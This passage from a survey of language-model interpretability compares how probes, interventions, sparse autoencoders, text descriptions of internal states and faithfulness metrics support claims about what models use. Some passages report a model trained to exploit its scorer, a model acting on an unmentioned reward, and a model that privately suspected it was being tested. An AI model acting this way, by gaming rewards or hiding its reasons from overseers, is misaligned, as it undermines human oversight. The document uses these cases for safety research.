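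The disagreement about scope has no clear answer, because whether a probe's result is local or global depends on what the researcher reports. The probe's accuracy over thousands of sentences is a global finding about the model. Applying the trained probe to one word in one review gives a local finding, such as that the film-review classifier's state for "superb" marks it as an adjective.

Neither result shows that "superb" being an adjective affected the classifier's 0.90. Lyu and colleagues' reason for excluding probes is therefore more useful than the other surveys' reasons for placing them where they do. Madsen and colleagues blur this point by describing the table row that contains probes as being about the linguistic information a model uses. Two experiments from 2020 show that a probe can't establish that a model uses the information.

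### Information that a model encodes without needing it

Ravichander and colleagues trained networks on about 70,000 sentence pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense. The pairs came from MultiNLI, a collection of about 393,000 pairs with the same three labels as SNLI (entailment, contradiction and neutral). Since tense never varied, it couldn't help a network tell the labels apart. For comparison, the researchers trained other networks on the same number of ordinary pairs, then probed both kinds of network for tense. They repeated the experiment with pairs whose subjects were all singular, and again with pairs whose objects were all singular.

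The table gives the probes' accuracy for one recurrent network, where guessing would get 50%.

| Training of the network | Tense | Subject number | Object number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs | 82.9% | 79.5% | 76.1% |
| Pairs in which the property never varied | 82.8% | 78.8% | 75.5% |
| Ordinary pairs, word embeddings learned from scratch | 63.8% | 68.5% | 63.9% |
| Property never varied, word embeddings learned from scratch | 63.1% | 69.1% | 63.8% |

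The first two rows are almost the same, so a probe's accuracy doesn't show whether the property was useful for the task. Much of the information seems to have come from the word embeddings that the networks in these rows started with, which had been trained earlier on other text and already contained a good deal of grammar. Without them, in the other two rows, the probes did much worse but still beat chance, whether or not the property varied. The probes couldn't memorise which verbs were in the past tense, because the test sentences used different verbs from the training sentences.

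The rule that picked out past-tense sentences agreed with the standard labels only 89% of the time, so some sentences in other tenses were probably included. A second experiment avoids this problem by using artificial text. Networks learned to judge whether two strings of letters began with the same letter, a or b. Ravichander and colleagues inserted the letter c, which had no bearing on the answer, at random into half the strings. A probe could still detect the c well above chance, though less well in smaller networks, which may have less capacity for irrelevant information. The researchers didn't test transformers.

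They conclude that a negative result from a probe can be more informative than a positive one. If a capable probe finds no trace of tense, for example, the network probably isn't relying on it. They also consider probes useful when someone plans to reuse a network's states for another task, because the information available in those states is what matters then.

### Removing a property to see whether it was used

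Elazar and colleagues went further and removed the property from BERT's internal states. If BERT uses part-of-speech information to predict words, removing that information should make its predictions worse.

They began with a linear probe, which detects a property along certain directions in the space of possible states. For a single direction w of length 1, removing it from a state h leaves

h′ = h − (w · h)w

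If the state is (3, 4) and the probe relies on the direction (1, 0), removing that direction leaves (0, 4). They then trained a new probe on the altered states, removed its directions too, and repeated this until a new probe could barely do better than guessing the most common label. For a set of 12 parts of speech, this took 22 rounds and removed 264 of the 768 directions in BERT's states.

Removing that many directions could harm any network, so the study used two controls. One was to remove the same number of random directions. The other was to give the true labels back to the damaged model, retrain its last step and check whether its accuracy recovered.

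The next table shows how often BERT predicted the right word. Before any removal, it scored about 94%. The score was this high because BERT could see the word it was predicting.

| Property removed | Probe accuracy before removal | Directions removed | Word prediction after removal | After removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical role | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech (45 types) | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
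| Part of speech (12 types) | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Names | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Probes could detect both the 12 parts of speech and the starts of phrases. Removing information about the parts of speech lowered BERT's accuracy by 32 points, compared with about 4 for removing random directions. Removing information about the starts of phrases did not lower accuracy. So only the parts of speech help to explain BERT's predictions, at least at this point in the network. The surveys' axes don't capture this difference, because both probing results have the same scope, timing and access.

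Elazar and colleagues found almost no correlation between how accurately a probe predicts a property and the effect of removing that property. They tested only six properties, too few to establish how the two are related in general, but the result for phrase boundaries shows that a probe can predict a property accurately even if the model doesn't use it.

### What else the removal damages

The main objection to amnesic probing is that removing one property can damage others, as the result for grammatical role shows. Removing it meant removing 738 of 768 directions, and removing that many at random is enough to ruin BERT's predictions. Giving the roles back restored accuracy to only 73.8%, and Elazar and colleagues acknowledge that the removal must have taken unrelated features too. They still conclude that BERT needs grammatical roles, but the evidence is weak. When they hid the word to be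 predicted, as in BERT's training, accuracy was 4.7% whether they removed the roles or random directions. By their own rule, an equal effect from random directions means there is no evidence that the model uses the property.

The evidence about the 12 parts of speech is much better. Random removal did little harm, and giving the labels back raised accuracy to 97.3%. This is higher than the original 94% because the extra labels and retraining improve even an undamaged model by 3 to 4 points. Full recovery still doesn't prove that the removal took out only part-of-speech information, since the labels may help the model compensate for other information it lost.

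Ravichander and colleagues describe a similar asymmetry. A model that does just as well after losing a property didn't need it, but a model that does worse may have lost something else too. The finding about phrase boundaries is therefore firmer than the one about parts of speech. Still, BERT may use phrase boundaries in earlier layers, as Elazar and colleagues suggest, and linear probes can miss information that a network stores in a more complicated form. BERT may also make slight use of phrase boundaries when the word is hidden, since removing information about where phrases end lowered the score by 1.5 points, compared with 0.4 for removing random directions.

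### Changing one component at a time

Other researchers intervene on a particular part of a network. Suppose the film-review classifier gives the original review a probability of 0.90, and only 0.10 when "dreadful" replaces "superb". A researcher runs the "dreadful" version again, but swaps in the output that one attention head produced for the original review. If the probability rises from 0.10 to 0.50, that head's output is enough to account for half of the difference. (These numbers are invented.)

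This is direct evidence of use, and it is less destructive than deleting hundreds of directions because the new values come from a real run of the network. But mixing two runs may produce a state that the network never reaches by itself. Interventions can also miss parts that duplicate each other. If two heads carry the same information, replacing either one may change little, just as removing one word at a time missed the importance of "mediocre" and "bad".

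The larger limitation is that the finding covers only one head and one pair of reviews. Gao and colleagues say such interventions are more faithful locally than other post-hoc methods, but that their results are hard to combine into an account of a model's overall behaviour.

Madsen and colleagues' table separates causal analysis from probing by how each finding is communicated. It lists the study that traced gender bias to components of a language model as a class explanation and probes as global explanations. Descriptions of what individual neurons respond to are also global, in the "rules" category. Readers can't tell from these labels that only causal analysis tests what affects the output.

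### Sparse autoencoders

A probe can find only the properties that someone thought to look for. A sparse autoencoder avoids this by learning its own list of features. It is a second network, trained to rebuild each internal state as a sum of a few features from a large set. It might represent the state for "superb" as

state = 2.0 × feature 411 + 0.7 × feature 9,032 + remainder

A researcher then looks at the texts in which feature 411 is strongest and may label it "praise". (The numbers and the label are invented.) The remainder is what the autoencoder failed to reproduce. Gao and colleagues consider this error its main weakness, because an explanation based on features describes only an approximation of the state. A sparse autoencoder is similar to a surrogate model in this way, though it approximates the network's states instead of its predictions.

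Researchers adopted sparse autoencoders largely because single neurons seemed to mix unrelated concepts. One neuron in an early image network, for instance, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata disputed this reason in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026). Almost none of the neurons in that network's last layer were easy to interpret, but 99–100% were after ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same size and training data. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, proposes as a working hypothesis that researchers can study neurons directly, including in language models.

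If that is right, researchers could often do without the second network and its error. But the label on a feature or a neuron is based on what activates it, which is evidence of what the model encodes. To show that "praise" contributed to the 0.90, researchers would still need to intervene, for example by setting the feature to zero and running the rest of the network.

### Turning internal states into text

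The newest of these tools describe a state in ordinary sentences. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two copies of a language model together. The first receives an internal state and writes a description of it. The second reads only the description and tries to rebuild the state. Their measure of success is

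variance explained = 1 − (average squared error of the rebuilt states) / (average squared distance of the states from their mean)

A score of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and 0 means doing no better than always giving the average state. The trained systems scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

This score doesn't guarantee that the descriptions are true or even readable. The two copies could develop a private code, like the Trojan rationales that carry information in an unexpected way. To keep the text readable, the researchers first trained both copies on summaries written by another model. They found little sign of a code, since paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French made reconstruction only slightly worse.

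The descriptions contain some false statements. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description named a source that the passage never mentions. Statements were correct more often when they described general themes rather than specific details, and when they recurred at neighbouring tokens. But these checks only compare statements about the input text with the text itself, so they cannot verify statements about the model's internal processing.

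Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested some descriptions of a model's internal states by changing those states. They asked Claude Opus 4.6 to complete a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the description of its state at the end of that line mentioned "rabbit". They edited the description to fit "mouse", reconstructed a state from each version, and added the difference between them to the model's real state. About half the time, the model changed its rhyme as intended. This is evidence that the description captured something the model used, although adding a state related to "mouse" might make that word more likely even if it did not.

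A second test, which doesn't have this problem, used a prompt that asked for an odd number but offered a reward for even ones. The model usually gave an even number without mentioning the reward. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and altered the state to match, odd answers became more common than after a random change. The result is fragile because the original behaviour depended on small details of the prompt and didn't seem to replicate through the public interface.

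Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call the describing model a black box. Its description could include information that the state doesn't contain. Probes and sparse autoencoders are less prone to this because they apply simple operations to the state. A fluent description alone is therefore weaker evidence about the state than a probe with good controls, even though it looks more like an explanation.

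Its advantage is that it can suggest explanations nobody had thought of. In one test, AI agents investigated a model that researchers had trained to exploit known flaws in the system that scored its answers. Agents that could read the descriptions could find this root cause without seeing the training data. Sparse autoencoders didn't reliably help, because they revealed individual habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but not the motive that connected them.

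### What each result supports

All these methods are post-hoc and white-box, and most can give either local or global results. The claims they support differ more.

| Method | Claim it supports by itself | What a stronger claim needs |
|---|---|---|
| Probing classifier | The states contain information that correlates with a chosen property | Removal of the property, with controls |
| Amnesic probing | The model's performance depends on the removed directions | Evidence that those directions carry only that property |
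| Intervention on a component | The component affects this output | Repetition across inputs, and a test of what the component does |
| Sparse autoencoder | An approximation of the state contains a feature that people can label | An intervention on the feature |
| Description in text | A hypothesis about what the state contains | Confirmation by another method, then an intervention |

The weaker claims are enough for some purposes. In December 2026, Lindsey explained in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team had moved away from its long-standing aim of fully breaking networks down into understandable parts. It now gives more weight to research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) reported in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier,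 from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving practical problems directly.

One of Lindsey's reasons is that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so monitors that read only text may miss more. A monitor that inspects internal states can be useful even if it shows only what a model encodes. For example, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for signs that Claude Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested. Their descriptions of its internal states indicated this suspicion in more than 5% of transcripts in 10 of 16 evaluations, and in seven of those ten the model never mentioned it in writing. This is a reason to treat the evaluation results with caution, even without proof that the suspicion changed the model's behaviour.

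Lindsey also wants to investigate incidents in which a model has already misbehaved. Lindsey writes that these investigations often depend on what the model was "thinking" when it acted, or on what in its context drove the decision. Descriptions and probes can help with the first question. Answering the second also requires changing the suspected cause and observing whether the model acts differently, because a description of the model's state doesn't show what information the model used to decide.

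## How did faithfulness change the classification?

Faithfulness changed which methods surveys include and how they judge them, but surveys still use the old categories, such as "local", "post-hoc" and "white-box", to describe them. Nobody has managed to sort methods by faithfulness, because measured faithfulness depends on the model and the task, and different tests often give conflicting results for the same explanation.

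### Claims that need checking

In 2020, Jacovi and Goldberg gave five guidelines for evaluating faithfulness. They ruled out human judgement and user performance as evidence, and asked researchers to state which quality they are evaluating and not to score explanations against correct answers supplied by people. If a classifier calls a favourable review unfavourable, a faithful explanation would give the reason for that mistake, but that explanation would score poorly in an evaluation based on correct answers.

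Rudin had argued that self-explaining models give more faithful explanations than post-hoc methods can. In their remaining guideline, Jacovi and Goldberg reply that "inherently interpretable" is only a claim, and that researchers should check it with the same tests they use on post-hoc methods. Their example was attention, which several papers had treated as inherently interpretable until the 2019 experiments. Select-then-predict models and module networks later failed similar checks.

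Jacovi and Goldberg found that existing tests of faithfulness had no agreed definition behind them and that most papers had made up their own. But Jacovi and Goldberg traced the tests to three assumptions. Lyu and colleagues later pointed out the weaknesses listed in the last column.

| Assumption | Evidence against an explanation method | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way | It explains two such models differently, or it produces a surrogate whose outputs differ from the model's | Different procedures can give the same outputs |
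| A model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar | It explains two nearly identical reviews differently, although the verdict is the same | The model may really have had different reasons |
| Some parts of the input matter more than others, and they contribute independently | Removing the words with the highest scores barely changes the prediction | Words affect each other |

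Lyu and colleagues illustrate the second weakness with two imagined pictures of a cat that differ only in the length of its fur. A model could recognise the cat by its body in one picture and by its ears in the other, and a faithful method would then have to explain them differently.

The table also helps explain why the two sides in the attention debate argued about different things. According to Jacovi and Goldberg, Jain and Wallace relied on the assumption about similar inputs when they looked for different explanations of the same decision. Wiegreffe and Pinter relied more on the assumption about models, so they trained whole new models.

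Most researchers used these assumptions to find counterexamples showing that a method was not faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg thought this was unproductive. An explanation is simpler than the model, so it loses information and will always depart from the model's reasoning on some inputs. They called strictly faithful explanation a "unicorn" and wanted researchers to judge how faithful a method is instead. A method might be faithful enough for film reviews but not for question answering, or for one group of similar inputs but not for others. They left the formal definition to other researchers.

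The argument for treating faithfulness as a matter of degree is convincing, but it combines two faults, omission and falsehood. For example, the explanation "'Superb' raised the probability" may be true even though it leaves out everything else the classifier did. A graded measure would need to separate how much an explanation omits from how much of it is false.

### The old axes as properties

Lyu and colleagues organised their survey, which first appeared in 2022 and was published in 2024, around faithfulness. They covered only methods for explaining why a model makes a prediction, because only such explanations can be faithful or unfaithful. They therefore left out ordinary probing classifiers but included amnesic probing and the study that traced gender bias to parts of a language model.

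The survey describes methods by six properties. Time, model access and scope are the familiar three. The others are the unit of explanation (words, training examples, neurons or concepts), its form (scores, pictures, sentences or causal graphs) and its audience. The survey's summary table omits audience because audience depends on the task. The survey's main classification divides methods into five families.

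| Family | Example for the film review | Time | Access | Scope | Unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity-based | Training reviews with similar internal states | Post-hoc | White-box | Local | Examples, concepts |
| Analysis of internal structures | Attention weights | Post-hoc | White-box | Local, global | Features, interactions |
| Backpropagation-based | Integrated gradients | Post-hoc | White-box | Local | Features, interactions |
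| Counterfactual intervention | The probability without "superb" | Post-hoc | Either | Local, global | Features, examples, concepts |
| Self-explanatory | A sentence that the model writes with its verdict | Built-in | White-box | Local, global | Features, examples, concepts |

The old axes make a poor main division because four of the five families in the table are post-hoc, and three include both local and global methods. The families mostly group methods by how they produce explanations, which also determines how they can fail. For example, similarity-based methods assume that a model reasons the same way about inputs it represents the same way, and researchers have rarely tested the faithfulness of these methods.

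Counterfactual interventions can create broken inputs, and they also have a subtler problem that Lyu and colleagues call hindsight bias. Suppose a model has to find the answer to a question in a paragraph. If a researcher deletes everything except the answer, the model will choose it, but that doesn't show that the rest of the paragraph was irrelevant when the model had the full text. A sufficiency score has the same weakness, since it also measures what the model does after someone else has selected the text.

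LIME, SHAP and influence functions belong to the intervention family because they estimate what would happen if part of the input or training data were different. Integrated gradients is in another family, although its output looks just like LIME's.

This also clarifies the term "saliency method". Some taxonomies used it for gradient-based methods, and Bastings and Filippova used it in the subtitle of their paper on attention. But "saliency" describes only the unit (input features) and the form (importance scores), and Lyu and colleagues observe that each of their families contains methods that fit this description. A heatmap of attention weights is therefore also a saliency explanation, and one has to name the family to say how it differs from a gradient heatmap.

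### What stays mixed

Lyu and colleagues define four of their five families by what a method does, but they define the self-explanatory family by when the explanation appears. As a result, this family includes methods with very different guarantees of faithfulness. Some systems get the answer by running a written program, while others are predict-then-explain models, which Lyu and colleagues say have the same faithfulness problem as every post-hoc method.

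The definitions also allow a method to belong to two families. Rajagopal and colleagues' classifier, which retrieves similar phrases from the training data, appears under similarity-based methods, a family marked "post-hoc", but Lyu and colleagues describe it as self-explanatory. The label "white-box" is also odd for a chain of thought, since anyone can read one without access to the weights if the developer displays it.

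Lyu and colleagues don't say which family is most faithful, because each contains too many different methods. They recommend choosing methods that were designed with faithfulness in mind and then tested for it. This advice is sensible, but the table doesn't show which methods meet both conditions.

### Leaving the old choice behind

In *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm*, Madsen and colleagues went further and rejected the choice between post-hoc and self-explaining methods, which they call the post-hoc and intrinsic paradigms. Supporters of the intrinsic paradigm believe that only models designed to be explained can be explained, while supporters of the post-hoc paradigm believe that any model can be, though it may be very hard.

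Madsen and colleagues think neither side has achieved much. Most companies lack the expertise to build special models, so they adopt a general-purpose one and think about explanations later. Post-hoc methods suit them, but researchers keep proposing such methods and then debunking them. Without any guarantee, nobody could be sure that a method is faithful.

Their three alternatives combine elements of both approaches. Each uses an ordinary network, without the restricted architecture of a decision tree or a module network, but trains it with explanation in mind.

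Some researchers train the model so that a chosen explanation method becomes faithful to it. For example, an algorithm might remove the words it considers unnecessary while the model learns to predict from the rest. But when researchers trained an explaining network and a predicting network together, the explainer often learned to encode the prediction in its selection, as in the Trojan explanations of select-then-predict models. Training the two separately helps, but the explanations may still be unfaithful on unfamiliar inputs.

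Another approach is to train the model so that researchers can get a valid measure of faithfulness with little computation. They can then search for the explanation with the best faithfulness score.

The last is to have the model produce both the prediction and the explanation, as chatbots do. Madsen and colleagues call this the self-explaining paradigm. Unlike the earlier surveys, they include justifications written after the answer under this term and exclude decision trees. The main obstacle is that training rewards explanations that people like, and people don't know how the model works. Madsen and colleagues knew of no solution and considered the approach dangerous without solid evidence.

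These categories partly overlap with the old axes. If a researcher searches for important words after the model has made its prediction, the explanation is post-hoc by timing, however the model was trained. The new scheme separately distinguishes methods by whether the model was trained to be explained or tested. The term "intrinsic" had combined this distinction with when the explanation arises.

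### Training a model for the erasure test

*Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* presents the best-developed example of a measurable model. The paper aimed to stop the erasure test from giving the model out-of-distribution input.

The researchers used RoBERTa, a relative of BERT. Such models are first trained to fill in masked words, usually with only 12% or 15% of a text masked, and they can lose the ability to handle masks during further training for a task. An erasure test, however, may mask anything from none of the words to all of them. The remedy is to include masked texts in that further training. Half of each batch stays intact, and in the other half each text has a random share of its words masked, from 0% to 100%.

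Models trained only on masked texts lost accuracy and often failed to train properly. When half the training texts were left intact, accuracy on ordinary text didn't fall across 16 datasets, but training took roughly twice as many passes through the data, and some runs on two artificial datasets were unstable.

Next, the researchers checked whether the models could handle masked text. When every word was masked, ordinary models did worse than always guessing the most common label, while the specially trained ones matched that baseline. The researchers then used a statistical test to compare the networks' internal values for masked texts with the values expected from validation data. Only the specially trained models passed consistently. Passing doesn't prove that the values match, since the test can only fail to find a difference, but earlier erasure studies hadn't checked at all.

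To measure faithfulness, the researchers mask the most important tenth of the words, recompute the importance scores, mask the next tenth, and so on. Recomputing deals with repetition. In "a superb, wonderful film", "wonderful" may matter only after "superb" has gone. The result is a curve of accuracy against the share of words masked, which they compare with the curve for random masking. Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*, had introduced a summary of these curves:

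score = (average gap between the random curve and the method's curve) / (average gap between the random curve and accuracy with everything masked)

Suppose a classifier gets 90% of reviews right, and 50% with every word masked. With half the words masked, it gets 80% if they are random and 60% if an explanation method chose them. If accuracy changes steadily between these points, the average gaps are 10 and 25 points, so the score is 40%. Zero means no better than random. (These numbers are invented.)

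The next table gives the real scores for sentences from film reviews. The sign of a word's score shows whether the word counts for or against a label, and some methods can either keep the sign or ignore it.

| Method | Ignoring signs | Keeping signs |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 40.4% | – |
| Input times gradient | 23.5% | −12.2% |
| Integrated gradients | 45.3% | 105.6% |
| Masking one word at a time | 54.9% | 171.3% |
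| Search for the best masking order | – | 187.3% |

Scores can exceed 100% because masking "superb" but leaving "thin" can push the classifier towards the wrong verdict, which is worse than guessing. A method that ignores signs might mask both words early.

The methods that use masking did best, which the researchers attribute to training on masks. That is plausible, since masking a word no longer gives the model a strange input. But these methods also resemble the test. The search for the best order tries to maximise the quantity that the test measures, so its high score is unsurprising. Training on masks doesn't answer this objection, which Lyu and colleagues raise as the most fundamental one to erasure tests. Such a test treats one kind of explanation as the truth and judges the others by it.

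The results also don't show directly that the training made explanations more faithful. The test isn't valid on ordinary models, so the researchers had no valid score to compare with. The curves also measure accuracy against correct labels, which doesn't fit well with Jacovi and Goldberg's guideline. The method does give a sound answer to the narrower question of which words this particular model needs to answer correctly.

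### Results that change with the model

If faithfulness is used to classify methods, each method should stay in the same group when the model or task changes. The best evidence on whether methods do so comes from the 2021 study that introduced the score above. Madsen and colleagues retrained the model after each round of masking instead of preparing it for masks in advance.

Earlier researchers had used retraining on images, but without recomputing the importance scores. On an artificial problem with four equally informative features, Madsen and colleagues' version removed the features in the right order and the earlier one didn't. They then tested four ways of scoring words on eight datasets, with a recurrent network and with RoBERTa. The table shows three of the datasets. It has no attention scores for RoBERTa because RoBERTa has many sets of attention weights and no standard way to combine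 them.

| Dataset and model | Attention | Gradient | Input times gradient | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs (SNLI), recurrent | 36.5% | 18.7% | −10.7% | −13.9% |
| Sentence pairs (SNLI), RoBERTa | – | 50.7% | 41.0% | 56.7% |
| Film-review sentences, recurrent | 15.7% | 7.6% | 28.0% | 37.8% |
| Film-review sentences, RoBERTa | – | 26.1% | 18.6% | 32.9% |
| Artificial story questions, recurrent | 75.4% | 66.3% | 66.7% | 34.6% |
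| Artificial story questions, RoBERTa | – | 57.8% | 48.1% | 42.0% |

The ranking of the methods changed with the model and the task. On sentence pairs, integrated gradients was the best method for RoBERTa but worse than random for the recurrent network. It was also the best on film reviews and the worst on story questions, even though it takes about 50 times as much computation as a plain gradient. Madsen and colleagues concluded that they couldn't recommend any method in general, and that people should measure faithfulness for their own task and model.

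Attention did better on this test than the 2019 debate would suggest, but the test is also less demanding. A positive score shows that high-attention words are more useful than random words to a retrained network. It does not show that the original network relied on them in the way a heatmap implies.

Retraining has another problem besides changing the model. The scores explain the correct label, so masking removes "bad" mainly from negative reviews. Any "bad" that remains then becomes a sign of a positive review, and the retrained model can use it to predict the label. This makes a method look less faithful than it is.

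The results of the two tests agree only in part. On film reviews, when signs are ignored, integrated gradients ranked first in both, the plain gradient second and input times gradient third. On the story questions, the plain gradient beat integrated gradients by 57.8% to 42.0% with retraining, but with masked training they were nearly level, at 96.3% and 98.3%. The models weren't identical, so both results may be accurate, each for its own network.

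### Measures that disagree about the same explanation

With written explanations the conflict is sharper. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) compared two measures of faithfulness on questions that need common sense. They gave opposite verdicts on 36% of explanations from Mistral 7B, and on 51% to 54% of those from GPT-4o mini and two Llama models. Two coins would disagree half the time. (The comparison is rough, because it depends on how often each measure gives a pass.)

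Some disagreement is legitimate, because measures with the same name can test different things. Suppose a model fills in a short form before judging a review, writing "acting: strong, plot: weak", and is told to give a favourable verdict if the acting is strong. A favourable verdict is then consistent with the form. *Breaking the Chain* (2026) counts this consistency as one level of faithfulness, but warns that the model may have ignored the form and judged the review directly. The stricter level also requires the verdict to change correctly when a researcher edits the form, for instance to "acting: weak".

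*From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) makes the same distinction within the network. Its correlational measures test whether the same concepts are active when a model answers directly and when it reasons in writing. Its causal measure is how far the probability of the answer falls when the shared concepts are removed. If the probability hardly falls, the overlap is little evidence that the written reasoning reflects what produced the answer.

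Measures of faithfulness can disagree because they define it differently, but some measures may also be bad. Lyu and colleagues noted that this is hard to check, because anyone who already knew which explanations were faithful would not need a measure.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, got around the difficulty by changing what a model knows. They made two versions of a language model, one edited so that Rihanna is a researcher and the other so that she is a lawyer. Asked whether Rihanna is a singer, both should answer no, but for different reasons. "Rihanna is a researcher" is then a faithful explanation for one version and an unfaithful one for the other. A good measure should give the faithful explanation the higher score, and the fraction of pairs in which it does so is its diagnosticity:

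diagnosticity = (pairs in which the faithful explanation scores higher) / (all pairs)

They tested seven measures on two models with seven and nine billion parameters, using fact-checking, analogies, counting and multi-step questions. The measures included cutting a chain of thought short and inserting mistakes into it, which Lanham and colleagues had used. All seven often did no better than a random baseline.

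This is a serious result for anyone who wants to rank explanations by such measures, but it has limits. In the main experiments, Zaman and Srivastava made the edits by putting new facts in the prompt, and they wrote the explanations to fit the edits instead of taking them from the models. A model might also answer no for reasons unrelated to the edit. Measures that give a number did better than those that give only a pass or fail, perhaps partly because the formula counts ties as failures and pass-or-fail measures produce many ties.

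*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) also includes a framework for checking measures of chain-of-thought faithfulness. More broadly, Sun believes no single measure or form of explanation is enough for every task.

Faithfulness therefore can't serve as an axis of classification. LIME is local whether the model is a recurrent network or a transformer, because it explains one prediction, but whether a method is faithful depends on the model, the task and the test. Søgaard defines faithfulness in terms of fitting error, which would make the label more stable, but under that definition local methods can't be unfaithful. A survey can still record which assumption a method depends on and which tests it has passed on which models. The evidence supports this kind of record, though it is less convenient than a column marked "faithful".

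### The axes in current surveys

Recent surveys of large language models have kept most of the old vocabulary. Amara, Sevastjanova and El-Assady (2024), in *Challenges and Opportunities in Text Generation Explainability*, separate local from global explanations, self-explaining from post-hoc ones, and methods that work on any model from those that take account of the particular model. They add that explanations should be faithful whatever their category. In 2026, Shilpika and colleagues still listed the distinctions between intrinsic and post-hoc explanations and between local and global ones, along with the object of explanation and evaluation criteria.

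Atakishiyev and colleagues divide the field into local explainability, which concerns a model's outputs on particular tasks, and mechanistic interpretability, which concerns its inner workings. This division reflects how researchers now group themselves, but the categories overlap because the first is defined by scope and the second by subject. For example, a study that traces one answer through a few attention heads is both local and mechanistic.

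They also summarise several other schemes. Zhao and colleagues separate models adapted by further training from models steered with prompts, and also discuss local and global methods. Singh and colleagues distinguish explaining a whole language model from explaining one of its outputs. Their local methods include retrieving documents to support an answer, which resembles what Danilevsky and colleagues called provenance. Luo and Specia keep the division between local and global methods but add the use of explanations to improve a model, for example by editing it.

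Sun sorts explanations by form, into highlighted parts of the input, written explanations and chains of thought. A user can easily tell these apart, but the form alone doesn't show whether a written explanation came before or after the answer.

The word "local" has also become less precise. The film-review classifier makes one prediction per review, whereas a language model that writes a 50-token reply makes 50. The model picks each token at random from its probabilities, so a second run may produce a different token and therefore a different explanation. Amara and colleagues explain one next token at a time, and point out that many tokens, such as "the", are hardly worth explaining. Shilpika and colleagues instead score each word of the prompt by its effect on the whole reply. Both explanations are local, but a prompt word that strongly affects one token may have little effect on the rest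 of the reply.
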